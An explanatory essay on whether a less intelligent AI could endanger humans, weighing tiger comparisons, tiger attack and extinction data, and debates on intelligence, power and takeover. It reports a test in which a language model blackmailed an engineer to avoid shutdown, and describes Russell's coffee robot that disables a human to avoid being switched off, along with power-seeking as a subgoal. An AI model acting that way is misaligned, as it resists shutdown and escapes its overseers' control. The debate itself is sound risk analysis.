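# Can a less intelligent AI endanger humans? The comparison with tigers

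## What the tiger comparison says

The tiger comparison is an argument that artificial intelligence (AI) could endanger people without being more intelligent than they are, because a tiger is less intelligent than a person and can still kill one. It is meant to counter the view that AI becomes worth worrying about only once it outthinks humans. The obvious reply is that tigers are a poor example, because humans have driven them to the edge of extinction. If AI is like the tiger, humanity as a whole would seem to have little to fear from it.

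The tiger comparison and the reply to it are both factually correct, but they address different questions. A tiger can kill a hiker, which is a counterexample to the claim that a less intelligent creature cannot be dangerous. The reply is that humans as a species have prevailed over tigers in the long run. Individual people can still be in danger from a less intelligent AI even if humanity as a whole would prevail over it. Showing that such an AI could kill people is therefore not enough to show that it could end humanity.

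The step from animal to machine also needs more justification than it usually gets, because a tiger makes up for its lack of intelligence with teeth, claws and bulk, and a computer program has none of these. In *AI risk ≠ AGI risk* (March 2023), which doesn't mention tigers, Gary Marcus suggested that what matters is power. Marcus, a scientist and long-standing critic of large language models (the text-producing systems behind chatbots), doubted that these models would lead to superhuman machines. He worried about them anyway, because "the critical variable is not intelligence but power", which in practice often means access. A single idiot with the nuclear codes could in principle destroy the world. His near-term concern was "mediocre AI": unreliable software that a great many people use and that can act on the outside world. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) focuses on specific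 capabilities instead, arguing that AIs could cause a catastrophe with only a few of them and without matching humans in the rest.

### Four different tigers

The comparison has many versions, and it isn't clear who made it first. Several well-known people have also used tigers to make different arguments, which are easy to mistake for this one.

One version of the comparison appears on a web page by the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on the risks of powerful technologies. *The Top Myths About Advanced AI* answers the supposed myth that machines can't control humans by saying that "humans control tigers not because we are stronger, but because we are smarter." It adds that if humans give up their place as the smartest on the planet, they might also give up control. The page has no byline, but the quotation site Quotewise credits the line to Max Tegmark, the physicist who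 co-founded the institute. In this version, humans are in the tiger's position, and the AI is in the position humans hold now. The line is a short form of the second-species argument, which holds that humans rule other animals through greater intelligence, so a more intelligent AI would come to rule humans. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers this argument the most succinct case for AI risk, though far from airtight.

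An opinion post on HackerNoon objects that people can put tigers in cages because they have cages, so equipment matters rather than intelligence. This seems half right. People have cages because they were intelligent enough to work out how to build them. But intelligence had to produce equipment before it gave people this power, and it is very little help to someone who meets a tiger with no cage, gun or car.

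Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize in physics for his work on neural networks, said in CBS News' *"Godfather of AI" Geoffrey Hinton warns AI could take control from humans* that "we are like somebody who has this really cute tiger cub." The owner should worry unless they can be very sure that the cub won't want to kill when it is grown. The cub stands for today's AI and the adult for a later one. Unlike a real tiger, the adult in Hinton's comparison may be more intelligent than its owner. Nolan, in *'Godfather of AI' says AI is like a cute tiger cub* (2025), quotes him from the same interview on the possibility that these systems "will get much smarter than us" and then take control.

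Hinton extended the comparison that July, calling AI "a tiger cub that can already blackmail you" in a conversation transcribed in Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025). He was referring to a test in which a language model blackmailed an engineer who was about to switch it off. Of everything in his version, this remark comes closest to the argument that a less intelligent AI can endanger humans, since it concerns harm from the cub. Yicai Global's *'AI Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Warns About AI Takeover Risks at WAIC* reports that he said in Shanghai later that month that the owner of a pet tiger can either train it not to attack or get rid of it, but that getting rid of AI is no longer an option. The comparison is weakest when it comes to growth. A cub grows into a tiger whatever its owner does, whereas AI systems become more capable because companies spend money on improving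 them.

The most recent tiger comparison is in *You are no longer the smartest type of thing on Earth* (Smith, 2026), by the blogger Noah Smith. Smith's pet rabbit bit his finger by accident while trying to move a towel, and he needed some ointment and a band-aid. Had the rabbit been a tiger, he writes, he would be dead, which is why people mostly keep pets that are weaker than they are and that they can restrain. Smith applies the same principle to intelligence. Humans have never had to live beside anything more intelligent than themselves, but he expects that they will within a couple of years, or arguably already do. He concludes that everyone will spend the rest of their lives "sleeping next to a tiger". The tiger's strength stands for the AI's superior intelligence, so the essay is about an AI more intelligent than humans, even though real tigers are less intelligent.

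| Version | What the tiger stands for | More intelligent side | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plain argument | A less intelligent AI with some other advantage | Humans | An AI need not outthink people to harm them |
| Tegmark's line, from the Future of Life Institute | Humanity, after AI has overtaken it | AI | Humans might lose control |
| Hinton's cub, as he described it to CBS News | AI, young now and grown later | AI, once grown | Worry now about what the grown AI will want |
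| The bedside tiger of Smith | AI, with strength standing for superior intelligence | AI, soon or already | People will live beside something they cannot restrain |

Only the plain argument is about an AI less intelligent than humans, so it doesn't depend on evidence that AI will keep improving. If AI progress stopped tomorrow, the argument would be just as strong, but the fears of Tegmark, Hinton and Smith would lose most of their force. If AI overtakes humans in every respect, the plain argument will still be valid, but its premise that AI is less intelligent will be false.

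### Intelligence and power

Intelligence here means the ability to work out how to reach goals in many kinds of situation. A traveller who misses the last train home uses it to get to bed that night, by comparing the night bus with a taxi and remembering a friend who lives nearby. Intelligence consists of several abilities, so the same traveller may be bad at filling in a tax return.

That raises the question of whether "less intelligent" means anything. *Doesn't intelligence consist of multiple skills?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses the example of two siblings. If one composes better music and the other writes better novels, nobody can say which is smarter. If one is better at a single thing and the other at two thousand, refusing to rank them starts to look silly. A person and a tiger are like the second pair, while a person and an AI are often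 closer to the first. Smith lists things AI can do that most people can't, including winning gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, solving outstanding mathematical problems and earning top grades in graduate courses, but grants that humans still do some mental work better.

A single success or failure also doesn't settle whether an AI is more or less intelligent than humans. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues that even the most capable systems will sometimes fail at seemingly obvious tasks, and that such errors alone don't disprove outstanding general intelligence. An excellent score on an IQ test doesn't justify assuming broad ability either. Calling an AI weaker than humans is therefore incomplete without specifying the tasks at which it is weaker.

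Three kinds of AI system come up throughout the debate:

- A narrow system is strong in one or a few tasks and weak or useless elsewhere, like a program that plays only chess. The Future of Life Institute's *Benefits & Risks of Artificial Intelligence* describes all existing AI this way, which was reasonable when the institute wrote it and is now out of date.
- A superintelligence is an AI far better than the best humans at nearly every mental task. The *Superintelligence FAQ* has a looser definition, "a mind that is much more intelligent than any human".
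- An AI agent takes a series of actions towards a goal with little human direction. A chatbot that lists flights to Boston is not acting as one; a system that picks the flight, pays for it and rebooks when the airline cancels is.

In a conversation that Digital Watch transcribed, Hinton says that AI agents must be able to set themselves subgoals, just as someone travelling from Switzerland to North America must first get to an airport. He argues that getting more power helps with almost any goal, so agents will tend to adopt it as a subgoal.

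Power is what an agent can bring about in the world. It can come from intelligence, but also from strength, numbers, tools, money, allies or authority granted by others. A caretaker with a master key can do more inside an apartment building than its cleverest tenant. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) treat an AI system's "effective power" as depending on its cognitive abilities, its autonomy, its resources, the authority people delegate to it, its coordination with other systems and its surroundings, including any controls people have put in place. They don't claim to know how these factors combine, or that more of any one always means more risk. But because cognitive ability is only one factor, a system of limited ability can have large effects if it is widely used or holds a critical position, and a highly intelligent one can have hardly any.

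Some people prefer a definition of intelligence that includes power. The forum post *AI as the slightly unbeatable opponent* defines intelligence as whatever allows an agent to choose what happens, even against active opposition. Building an AI more intelligent than all humans then means giving up control over it, but only because of how the word is defined. By the same definition, a tiger that kills a struggling man is more intelligent than he is, at least for that minute, which rules out the possibility that a less intelligent agent could be dangerous. Keeping intelligence and power separate leaves that possibility open to evidence.

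### Threats and levels of harm

Something is a threat when it has the ability, the opportunity and the tendency to do harm. A driver reading a text message on a busy street meets all three conditions. The car provides the ability, the pedestrians crossing ahead the opportunity, and the driver's inattention the tendency. A securely caged tiger has the ability and quite possibly the tendency, but not the opportunity.

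The tendency need not involve hatred. Smith's rabbit bit him by mistake. In an example from the Future of Life Institute, people building a hydroelectric dam flood the anthill on the site out of indifference to the ants. The tendency doesn't require consciousness either. A heat-seeking missile behaves as though it had the goal of hitting its target, and it is dangerous whether or not it feels anything. The corresponding worry about AI is misalignment, in which a system's aims or habits differ from what its makers or users intended.

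People confuse different levels of harm without noticing, as reports of Hinton's estimates show. CBS News reported that he saw a 10 to 20 percent risk of AI taking control from humans. Yicai Global gave the same range for human extinction within three decades, citing a speech in December 2024. Fortune (2025) gave it as the chance of AI "displacing and wiping out humans". Hinton calls such numbers gut feelings, so the exact figure hardly matters here. But losing control and going extinct are different events, and a reader of these reports could not tell which one he was estimating.

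The lowest level of harm is the death of individuals, as in a car crash. A catastrophe is mass death or the collapse of societies, such as a famine that kills millions. Disempowerment means that humans permanently lose control, like a person under a guardianship that can never be lifted, who may be housed and fed but has no say in anything. Extinction means that nobody is left. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that a disaster that killed billions would not be extinction if anyone survived. They say that because people live scattered across the world and depend on modern infrastructure to very different degrees, an argument for extinction has to explain what happens to the survivors. They also insist that evidence for one level of harm is not automatically evidence for the next.

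They put the point in terms of probability. Let $C$ be a catastrophe on the scale of civilization, and let $E$ be any of the permanent outcomes, which for them are extinction, lasting disempowerment and a collapse without recovery. Then, in slightly simplified notation,

$$P(E) = P(C)\,(1 - Q) + P(E \text{ without } C),$$

where $Q$ is the chance of avoiding every permanent outcome once the catastrophe has happened. They offer no numbers. With invented ones, a 10 percent chance of catastrophe and a $Q$ of 95 percent would give half a percent by the first route. The reply that humans nearly wiped out tigers amounts to a claim about this route: against a less intelligent opponent, humanity can take heavy losses and still come out on top. The final term covers permanent outcomes that no disaster precedes, such as people handing over one decision after another until they can't take them back.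 Tigers offer no guidance on that, since nobody has ever put one in charge of anything.

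## What tigers did to people, and people to tigers

Tigers have killed more people than any other big cat, and they still kill dozens every year. No count suggests that they ever threatened a whole country's population. People cut the number of wild tigers by roughly 97 percent in about a century. Many of the figures for both human deaths and tiger populations are unreliable.

### How many people tigers have killed

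British officials in India compiled yearly returns of deaths from wild animals. *Snakes*, an 1888 notice that credits the Times of India, summarises the return for 1886. Tigers killed 928 people that year, 90 more than in 1885. Snakes killed 22,134, about 24 times as many. Officials depended on local reports that they could seldom check, so these exact totals are less reliable than they look. The same return attributes 477 deaths in Bengal to jackals, which are not much bigger than foxes. Rabies or careless classification could explain some of those deaths.

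Other old figures are less reliable. *Man-Eating Tigers*, a notice from July 1860, claims without giving a source that tigers had carried off 1,500 Chinese people since January 1859 in Johore, at the southern end of the Malay Peninsula.

The most famous count is for a single animal, the Champawat tigress, who hunted people in western Nepal and then in the Kumaon hills of northern India until the hunter Jim Corbett shot her in 1907. Smithsonian magazine's *Tigers at the Gate* puts her toll at 200 people in Nepal and 235 in India, and other accounts give a total of 436. The Nepalese figure is suspiciously round, but the total isn't absurd. Over about eight years, it would come to roughly one person a week, which is about how often a tiger needs a large kill. She had escaped other hunters and the Nepalese army before Corbett shot her, and he needed 298 men to drive her out of cover. Her toll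 was also very unusual. According to Smithsonian magazine, Corbett shot nearly 50 man-eating cats between 1906 and 1941, which had killed some 2,000 people in total. On these figures, the tigress alone accounts for more than a fifth of the deaths.

The Sundarbans, a mangrove forest shared by India and Bangladesh at the mouth of the Ganges, has the worst reputation for tiger attacks. *Ranging, Activity and Habitat Use by Tigers in the Mangrove Forests* cites records of 4,218 deaths there in six years of the 1860s, or about 700 a year, although that number may cover all of Lower Bengal. Tigers killed about 800 people over 20 years between the 1950s and the 1970s. Later estimates are 22 deaths a year on the Bangladeshi side from 1975 to 1999 and 36 a year on the Indian side, where searchers recovered only 28.5 percent of the bodies.

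Official figures for the Indian side are now much lower, but they contradict each other. ThePrint's *Tiger attacks claimed over 30 lives in Sunderban Reserve* (2026) reports that a minister told Parliament of 11 deaths in the reserve in 2022, two in 2023 and six in 2024, a total of 19. A table the same minister presented a year earlier, in the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change's *Human-Animal Conflict* (2025), shows only two deaths over those three years in all of West Bengal, the state that contains the reserve.

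Many villagers enter the forest illegally, and *Eco-psychiatry and Environmental Conservation* found that families keep deaths and injuries secret for fear of legal trouble.

Eastern Eye's *Why One Tiger Death in Yorkshire Raises Questions About Hundreds in India* (2026) reports that tigers killed 393 people across India between 2021 and 2025, or about 79 a year. The state of Maharashtra had 218 of the 378 deaths listed in the ministry's table for 2020 to 2024. The true total is probably higher. Discover Wildlife quotes an estimate of at least 500 deaths a year, more than six times the official average. It comes from one man, Rajeev Mathew, who collects reports of attacks from local newspapers and other sources because India has no central database.

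Nepal has better records. For *Tigers in the Neighborhood*, Dhakal, Lamichhane and colleagues (2026) gathered records of every attack that park and forest offices had registered from 2010 to 2024, then interviewed the survivors or the victims' relatives. They found 245 attacks and 141 deaths, about nine deaths a year. Families have a reason to report an attack because they must register it to claim government relief. The count is still probably a minimum. Officials rarely record attacks on trespassers in the core of a park, according to *Human–Tiger Conflict in and Around Chitwan–Parsa National Parks*.

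### Danger to a person and danger to a population

How dangerous tigers are depends heavily on whom one counts. On the Bangladeshi side of the Sundarbans, more than 1.7 million people live in the eight sub-districts along the forest edge, according to *Toward Human-Carnivore Coexistence*. With 22 deaths a year, the rate is

$$\frac{22}{1.7\ \text{million}} \approx 13\ \text{deaths per million people per year}.$$

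Most of those 1.7 million people were never near a tiger. Hundreds of thousands of people go into the forest each year to fish, cut wood or collect honey. If the number is 200,000 and all the victims were among them, the rate for this group is about 110 per million. For Bangladesh as a whole, the rate is close to zero. The table compares these rates with those for India, using rounded national populations.

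| Deaths from tigers | People counted | Deaths per million per year |
|---|---|---|
| 22 a year, Bangladeshi Sundarbans, 1975–1999 | 200,000 forest users (assumed) | 110 |
| The same 22 | 1.7 million living beside the forest | 13 |
| The same 22 | About 130 million in Bangladesh | 0.2 |
| 928 in British India, 1886 | About 200 million | 4.6 |
| 79 a year in India, 2021–2025 | About 1.4 billion | 0.06 |

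The population figures for Bangladesh date from around 2001, so the rates for earlier years would be somewhat higher. This hardly affects the comparison, because the rate based on the same 22 deaths is more than 600 times higher for forest users than for the country as a whole.

Undercounting doesn't change the conclusion for whole populations either. If the 1886 return missed nine deaths out of ten, tigers killed about 46 people per million that year, while a million people in British India would have had tens of thousands of births. Tigers could make a forest path deadly without visibly affecting the size of the population.

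### Why tigers attack

Most tigers avoid people. In *Human–tiger conflict*, a review of research on attacks and how to prevent them, Goodrich (2010) concludes that tigers sometimes hunt people but more often attack to defend themselves or their cubs. In a typical case, a villager might walk into a thicket where a tigress is resting with her cubs.

Injury makes an attack more likely. Goodrich cites research in which people had wounded 77 percent of the tigers that attacked humans, usually while trying to poach them. A tiger with a damaged leg or jaw may also be unable to catch deer. Corbett, quoted by Facts and Details, blamed wounds for nine man-eaters in ten and old age for the tenth. Sanctuary Nature Foundation notes that some of his man-eaters had porcupine quills in them, so hunters didn't cause all of those wounds. Injury doesn't explain every attack, because healthy tigers also kill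 people.

It is hard to tell how often tigers attack people out of hunger. The Quint describes an Indian environmental report that counted 43 deaths in the first half of 2025 and concluded that tigers increasingly prey on people for food. The tigers had eaten part of the victim in only four of those cases, which seems too few to support the conclusion. But an attack for food would look like self-defence if rescuers drove the tiger off before it could feed.

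When people clear forest or hunt out the deer that tigers eat, tigers turn to cattle and come closer to villages, where they meet more people. In Nepal, 69 percent of the attacks that Dhakal and colleagues studied took place in buffer zones, the areas around national parks where villagers are allowed to use the forest.

Whether a person survives a tiger attack depends partly on their posture and whether they are alone. Three quarters of the Nepalese victims who were bending or sitting when attacked died, compared with 41 percent of those who were upright. Victims in a group had about one-eighth the odds of dying that lone victims had, after adjusting for sex, education and posture. The study doesn't prove that being in a group saved them, but companions can shout, fight back or carry an injured person to a doctor.

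### How people nearly wiped out the tiger

The usual estimate is that about 100,000 tigers lived in the wild around 1900, but this is an informed guess because nobody counted them. The population was lowest around 2010, at about 3,200. The estimate for 2022 was 4,500, with a plausible range from 3,700 to 5,600. The latest global estimate is 5,711, according to the Press Information Bureau's *India Leads the Wilderness in Tiger Conservation* (2026), an Indian government publication. Demokraatti's *WWF* (2026), a Finnish news report on the conservation group's latest wildlife survey, dates the figure of about 5,700 to 2025. Some of the increase comes from better counting.

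Conservationists commonly estimate that tigers have lost more than 90 percent of their historical range. The Wildlife Conservation Society's *New IUCN Assessment Finds Hope for Tiger Recovery Despite Critical Depletion* (2025) reports that an assessment for the International Union for Conservation of Nature divided that range into 24 areas and found tigers extinct in nine of them.

Direct killing is the simplest part of the explanation. A rifle lets a hunter shoot from a tree or an elephant's back instead of coming within reach of the tiger's claws with a spear. Governments also paid people to kill tigers. In 1886 hunters in British India killed 1,464 tigers, more than the number of people tigers killed. They had killed 1,855 the year before, and contemporaries blamed the fall on rewards too small to interest professional hunters. Even at the 1886 rate, hunters would kill about 73,000 tigers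 in fifty years.

A tiger population can replace some of its losses, but each death can reduce it by more than one animal. When an adult female dies, Goodrich explains, fewer cubs are born and fewer survive. When an adult male dies, another may move into his territory and kill his cubs.

Farming harmed tigers more slowly. As farmers turned forest into fields, they removed the cover that tigers hunt in and most of their prey. Clearing the land also split the remaining forest into separate patches. A young tiger has to leave its mother's territory and find its own, and if plantations surround the patch, it may have nowhere to go. The tigers in the patch then breed only with one another.

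Tigers can also disappear from a forest that is still standing. People shoot or snare the deer and wild pigs, and their cattle eat the grass that the remaining deer need. With less prey, the forest supports fewer tigers, and some of them start killing livestock. Owners respond with guns, traps or poisoned carcasses. In Russia, retaliation of this kind accounted for 29.5 percent of recorded tiger deaths between 1970 and 1990, and official killing for another 23 percent. The loss of prey can be reversed. In India's Nagarahole National Park, prey numbers rose by about 80 percent after the authorities limited access, moved villages out of the park and increased patrols against poaching.

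The trade in body parts gave poachers a reason to continue after governments stopped paying for dead tigers. Goodrich notes that tigers sell for so much on the black market that conservation programmes struggle to offer villagers a comparable income. ThePrint reported in November 2024 that India had lost 71 tigers to poaching and other unnatural causes since 2021. People may not always kill tigers for profit. *Four Dead Tigers and a Lot of Unanswered Questions* (Haldar, 2026) describes the deaths of a tigress, her two cubs and a male within two days in a Maharashtra sanctuary. Investigators suspect they were poisoned.

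"Outcompeted" describes only some of what people did to tigers. In ecology, two species compete when both need a limited resource and one leaves less of it for the other. Clearing forest for farmland and hunting deer fit that definition. Bounties don't, because officials wanted the tigers themselves dead. The trade in skins and bones fits even less well, because there the tiger is the resource. People killed tigers deliberately and also took the land and prey that the survivors needed, often without thinking about tigers.

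### Why the collapse came so late

Modern humans have lived in southern Asia for at least 50,000 years, and there is no good reason to think the early ones were much less intelligent than people today. Yet about 100,000 tigers were still alive around 1900. The number then fell to 3,200 in about 110 years, roughly 0.2 percent of the time the two species had shared the region.

The contrast is somewhat oversimplified. Nobody knows how many tigers there were 10,000 years ago. Farmers had been clearing Asian forests for millennia, so the decline must have started well before 1900. Early hunters may also not have wanted to get rid of tigers, so the long coexistence doesn't prove that hunters couldn't have.

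Still, individual intelligence can't explain the speed of the collapse, because it didn't change much. Meanwhile, the human population grew and weapons improved. Governments could pay bounties across a subcontinent, and traders could sell a skin far from the forest where the tiger died. Intelligence could still be the underlying cause of human dominance, since people needed it to create rifles and markets, just as they did to create cages. But for most of their shared history, people lived alongside large numbers of tigers despite being more intelligent.

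### A recovery that depends on people

Tigers have begun to recover because governments changed their policies. India's official count rose from 1,411 in 2006 to 3,682 in 2022, according to figures given to the Rajya Sabha (2024), the upper house of its parliament. The 2006 count left out the Sundarbans, but that explains only a small part of the rise. India now has 58 tiger reserves on about 2.6 percent of its land. Nepal moved communities out of more than 900 square kilometres between 1973 and 2013, mostly by voluntary resettlement, and its tiger population rose from 121 in 2010 to 429 in 2026.

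These gains depend on continued protection. The Wildlife Conservation Society warns that if conservation stopped, tigers could disappear from up to eight more of the 24 areas, over half of those where they remain. If people restored tigers to all the suitable land they once occupied, there could be more than 25,000. Officials can also decide whether an individual tiger lives, since Indian law allows a state's chief wildlife warden to permit the hunting of one that endangers people.

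More tigers also mean more attacks, as Goodrich predicted in 2010. Around Nepal's Chitwan and Parsa parks, casualties averaged 4.6 a year in the five years up to 2019 and 11.4 a year in the next five. *Nepal's tiger population climbs to 429, nearly quadrupling since 2010* (The Himalayan Times, 2026) reports that the country now has more tigers than the roughly 400 its habitat can support. In India, nearly a quarter of all tigers live outside the reserves, according to *Rethinking conservation* (Nitnaware, 2026). Governments decide how many tigers to protect, but poor villagers face most of the risk. More than half of the victims in Nepal were collecting fodder or firewood.

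## Does the more intelligent side always win?

The tiger comparison and the reply to it both get from animals to AI through a general claim about intelligence. In steps, the tiger comparison runs:

1. Tigers are less intelligent than people.
2. Tigers kill people.
3. So being less intelligent than people doesn't stop something from killing them.
4. An AI could have some other advantage that lets it kill people.
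5. So an AI less intelligent than people could kill them.

The first two steps are true, and the third follows from them. But the argument depends mostly on the fourth, which has nothing to do with tigers. Anyone who thinks a particular AI is dangerous still has to say what advantage that AI has.

The reply runs:

1. Humans are more intelligent than tigers.
2. Humans nearly wiped out tigers because they were more intelligent.
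3. So when two kinds of agent come into conflict, the less intelligent kind loses.
4. The AI in question is less intelligent than humans.
5. So it would lose to humanity.

The problem is step 3, which bases a rule about every possible conflict on a single case. The rule sounds plausible partly because the second-species argument has made the same explanation of human success familiar. AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* (existential risk) illustrates the argument by quoting the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who says chimpanzees never flicked humanity's off switch because humans are an intelligent adversary and can plan around threats.

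The reply is that if intelligence put humans above tigers, it should keep them above any less intelligent AI. This confuses a sufficient condition with a necessary one. A royal flush is sufficient to win a hand of poker, but players win most hands without one. The second-species argument treats a large lead in intelligence as sufficient to win, while the reply depends on the much stronger claim that only the more intelligent side can win.

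The difference is easy to miss, because between two sides it can vanish. If the more intelligent side always won, however small its lead, then every winner would be the more intelligent side. But the second-species argument draws on humans and other animals, where the lead is enormous. Suppose, as a simplification, that a single number $L$ could express side A's lead in intelligence over side B, and that $k$ is a lead large enough to guarantee victory. The second-species argument supports at most

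$$\text{if } L > k, \text{ then A wins,}$$

while the reply needs

$$\text{A wins only if } L > 0.$$

Now let A be an AI slightly less intelligent than people, so that $L$ lies between $-k$ and 0. Neither A nor humanity has a lead greater than $k$, so the second-species argument implies nothing about who would win. The reply works for an AI as far behind people as a tiger is. For an AI closer to human intelligence, defenders of the reply would have to show that a small lead is enough to win.

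AI Impacts quotes a version of the second-species argument from Carlsmith that likens AI to a second species "more powerful than humans." Because this version assumes AI's power from the start, it doesn't depend on intelligence bringing power, but its premise is harder to establish.

### Elephants, gnats and a snake

Critics of the second-species argument cite animals whose intelligence did not make them dominant. Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, points out that elephants do not rule gnats and have no obviously greater control over the environment. Bostrom compared the gap between a superintelligence and a person to the gap between a person and a mouse. Ernest Davis (2014), a computer scientist, objects in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, asking what would follow if it were more like the gap between an elephant and a mouse. He adds that brains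 grew a great deal during evolution before humans appeared, without any comparable gain in power.

*Davis on AI capability and motivation*, a response from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objects that the gap between people and an advanced AI could be far larger than the gap between elephants and mice. Evolution would have had trouble producing some of the advantages a machine could have, so their absence in nature is weak evidence that engineers couldn't produce them.

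The elephant is also a weak test because it would gain nothing by controlling gnats, so the two were never in a contest. The brown tree snake and the birds of Guam, an island in the western Pacific, are a better test because the snake ate the birds.

People accidentally brought the brown tree snake to Guam shortly after the Second World War. According to *Biology and impacts of Pacific island invasive species* (2007), it spread across the island over the next two decades while the public and professionals barely noticed. It eliminated 13 of the 22 native bird species that bred there. The 12 forest species did worst; ten disappeared and the other two declined severely. *Impacts of the Brown Tree Snake*, which analysed surveys of northern Guam from 1976 to 1998, found severe effects on 17 of 18 native species.

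Julie Savidge's *Extinction of an Island Forest Avifauna by an Introduced Snake* (1987) gave evidence that the snake was responsible. The birds' ranges shrank as the snake's range grew. Snakes also took exceptionally many of the live birds used as trap bait in areas where the wild bird population had fallen, and few or none where it was stable.

The snake's victims include the Mariana crow, and crows are among the most intelligent birds. *NWRC Research Areas*, a page from APHIS, the US agency for animal and plant health, lists the Mariana crow among three forest species that survive in the wild, but says it is on the verge of extinction. Davis is right that nobody has a useful measure of intelligence across animals, so the comparison isn't exact, but few people would expect the snake to beat a crow at solving problems. The snake won because it hunts in trees at night, lives in every habitat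 on the island and can breed fast, and because the birds had never faced anything like it.

This refutes step 3 of the reply as a universal rule, and it does so for whole populations, whereas the tiger case covers only individual victims. A more modest rule may survive. Guam's birds couldn't study the snake, organise a search for it or invent a trap, and humans can do all of these. But people haven't got rid of the snake either. The US Geological Survey's *Brown Treesnake Project* still lists containing and controlling it among its priorities. People are in no danger of losing Guam to snakes, but their large lead in intelligence over the snake hasn't let them undo what it did while they weren't paying attention.

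Grace also looks at differences among people. Those with an IQ of 130 earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ, which is a modest advantage. Elected representatives are only slightly more intelligent than average. Human ability varies widely at least in chess, which is Grace's reply to the objection that people are too alike for intelligence to show its full effect. The gap between the best and worst human players is about 2,000 rating points, while an amateur is perhaps 400 to 2,800 points better than someone moving at random.

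Her evidence on income is less convincing when applied to conflict. Clever people live under the same laws as everyone else, and those laws exist partly to stop anyone from turning an advantage into control over others. Her figures show how much intelligence helps people within a working society, so they are weaker evidence of how much it would help something that ignored the rules.

Grace distinguishes two theories that people tend to conflate. The first is that whoever has more control now will have an even larger share later. The second is that whoever is more intelligent will gain control even if they start with less of it. She sees no good reason to assume the second. If she is right, the reply would be stronger without relying on intelligence. Humans start with nearly all the land, money, weapons and legal authority, and these might protect them even if the AI is more intelligent.

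### The stone-age genius

Both the reply and the second-species argument assume that humans prevailed because individual humans are so intelligent. Grace thinks this is mostly wrong. She compares Alice, a stone-age genius, with Bob, an ordinary American of today. Fetching a pot of water could take Alice until nightfall, while Bob can order drinks from across the oceans, along with furniture, electronics and information. Bob can do this largely because Alice and everyone who lived between them used their intelligence to work things out and shared what they learned, so that knowledge accumulated.

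Bob also benefits from better coordination. He has instant messaging and a global banking system, while Alice may have at most an occasional meeting of several tribes with some trade. A genius living today has much the same material life as Bob, which is hard to explain if individual intelligence is the source of human power. Grace writes that human-level intelligence on its own gets you "a piece of rope after millions of lifetimes." Tigers declined long after people had become as intelligent as they are now, which fits her account.

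An AI that has one person's intelligence and nothing else should therefore be about as powerful as Alice, and we shouldn't expect a somewhat more intelligent one to match a whole society. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took around a hundred thousand people several years, even though the famously brilliant scientist John von Neumann worked on it. Grace thinks that anyone who expects a slightly superhuman AI to produce better weapons than such a project is wrong by a factor of about a hundred thousand.

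She allows an exception for fields where what society can do depends on its few best people. If the best mathematicians can't solve a problem, a million ordinary ones probably can't either, so the first AI to solve it surpasses humanity as a whole while being only a little better than the best human. The open mathematical problems that Smith credits AI with solving are examples. This kind of success doesn't automatically bring control over factories or armies.

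Grace's argument weakens step 2 of the reply. If humans beat tigers with accumulated knowledge and organisation, then the outcome of a conflict with AI depends on who can use them. Tigers can't, but language models learn from a vast amount of human writing, and many AI agents can look up the rest. Grace's best guess is that AI systems will easily outdo humans at using shared information and coordinating with one another. An AI could therefore be less intelligent than Bob and still know far more chemistry, law and computer security.

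Some knowledge is harder to get. People pick up habits by working beside others, and the owner of a factory benefits from countless decisions that nobody wrote down. Grace thinks AI will probably have access to this knowledge too, if people give it the same opportunities they give each other.

The more intelligent side may not always win. Bob's power depends on how other people treat him. A shop has to take his money, and a court has to recognise that he owns his house. If he had no money or legal identity and a reputation for lying, he could get very few drinks from overseas. AI systems generally have no property or vote, and the income from their work goes to their owners, so they can't build up resources the way an ambitious employee can.

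A lack of trust also handicaps AI systems. A slightly misaligned system is worth less to its user because it does the job slightly wrong. Even a perfectly aligned one is worth less if the user can't verify its alignment, because relying on it is risky. For important work, people might therefore prefer a human with simpler tools, unless the AI is so much better that the risk seems worth taking.

Grace describes a future in which these barriers mostly hold. AI systems pursue various goals, but everybody treats them with suspicion. They are also very persuasive, so there is a constant danger that people will willingly hand them power. The barriers depend on people's willingness to maintain them, and people can bypass them without meaning to. For example, an AI that legally owns nothing may still operate its employer's bank account.

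### Whether an AI would want to win

A less intelligent AI with useful advantages would still need some tendency to use them against people. In Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator*, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern neural networks, and the neuroscientist Tony Zador argued that intelligence doesn't create that tendency. They think people link intelligence to dominance because the two went together in our often violent primate ancestors. But intelligence helps achieve goals without providing them, and it no more creates a drive to dominate "than horns do." Orangutans are highly intelligent and live mostly alone. Female Asian elephants form close groups without a clear hierarchy, while the males fight over mates. Animals acquired their survival instinct through natural selection, which AI systems never went through.

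If LeCun and Zador are right, their argument is reassuring about superintelligence but much less so about weaker systems, because a drive that doesn't come from intelligence can exist in a system that has little of it. Many animals that aren't clever fight for territory. We then couldn't infer what an AI is inclined to do from whether it is more or less intelligent than people.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and co-author of a standard AI textbook, replied that no such drive is needed. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces their 2019 Facebook exchange. Instrumental convergence generalizes Hinton's point about power, because very different goals require the same means, such as staying in operation. Russell imagined a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A human might switch it off, and the robot has a button that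 switches off the human. If $p$ is the chance that the human would otherwise stop it, and a successful delivery is worth 1, the robot's expected reward is $1 - p$ if it leaves the button alone and 1 if it presses it. The robot therefore presses the button however small $p$ is, even though it has no hatred or survival instinct.

Zador objected that killing people is risky, because they retaliate. One can add this to Russell's example as a chance $c$ that pressing the button backfires and the coffee never arrives. The robot then does better by pressing it only if

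$$1 - c > 1 - p, \quad \text{that is,} \quad p > c.$$

In Russell's toy world $c$ is zero, and his conclusion is correct. Zador was talking about the real world, where $c$ may be close to 1. It probably would be close to 1 for an AI weaker than humanity, which seems to favour the view that such an AI would behave well.

But the robot acts on its own estimate of $c$. Lower intelligence makes an AI less likely to win a conflict, and also less likely to realise that it can't win. It may be bad at predicting how people will respond, so it could start a conflict that it is bound to lose. Man-eating tigers attacked people even though this often got them shot.

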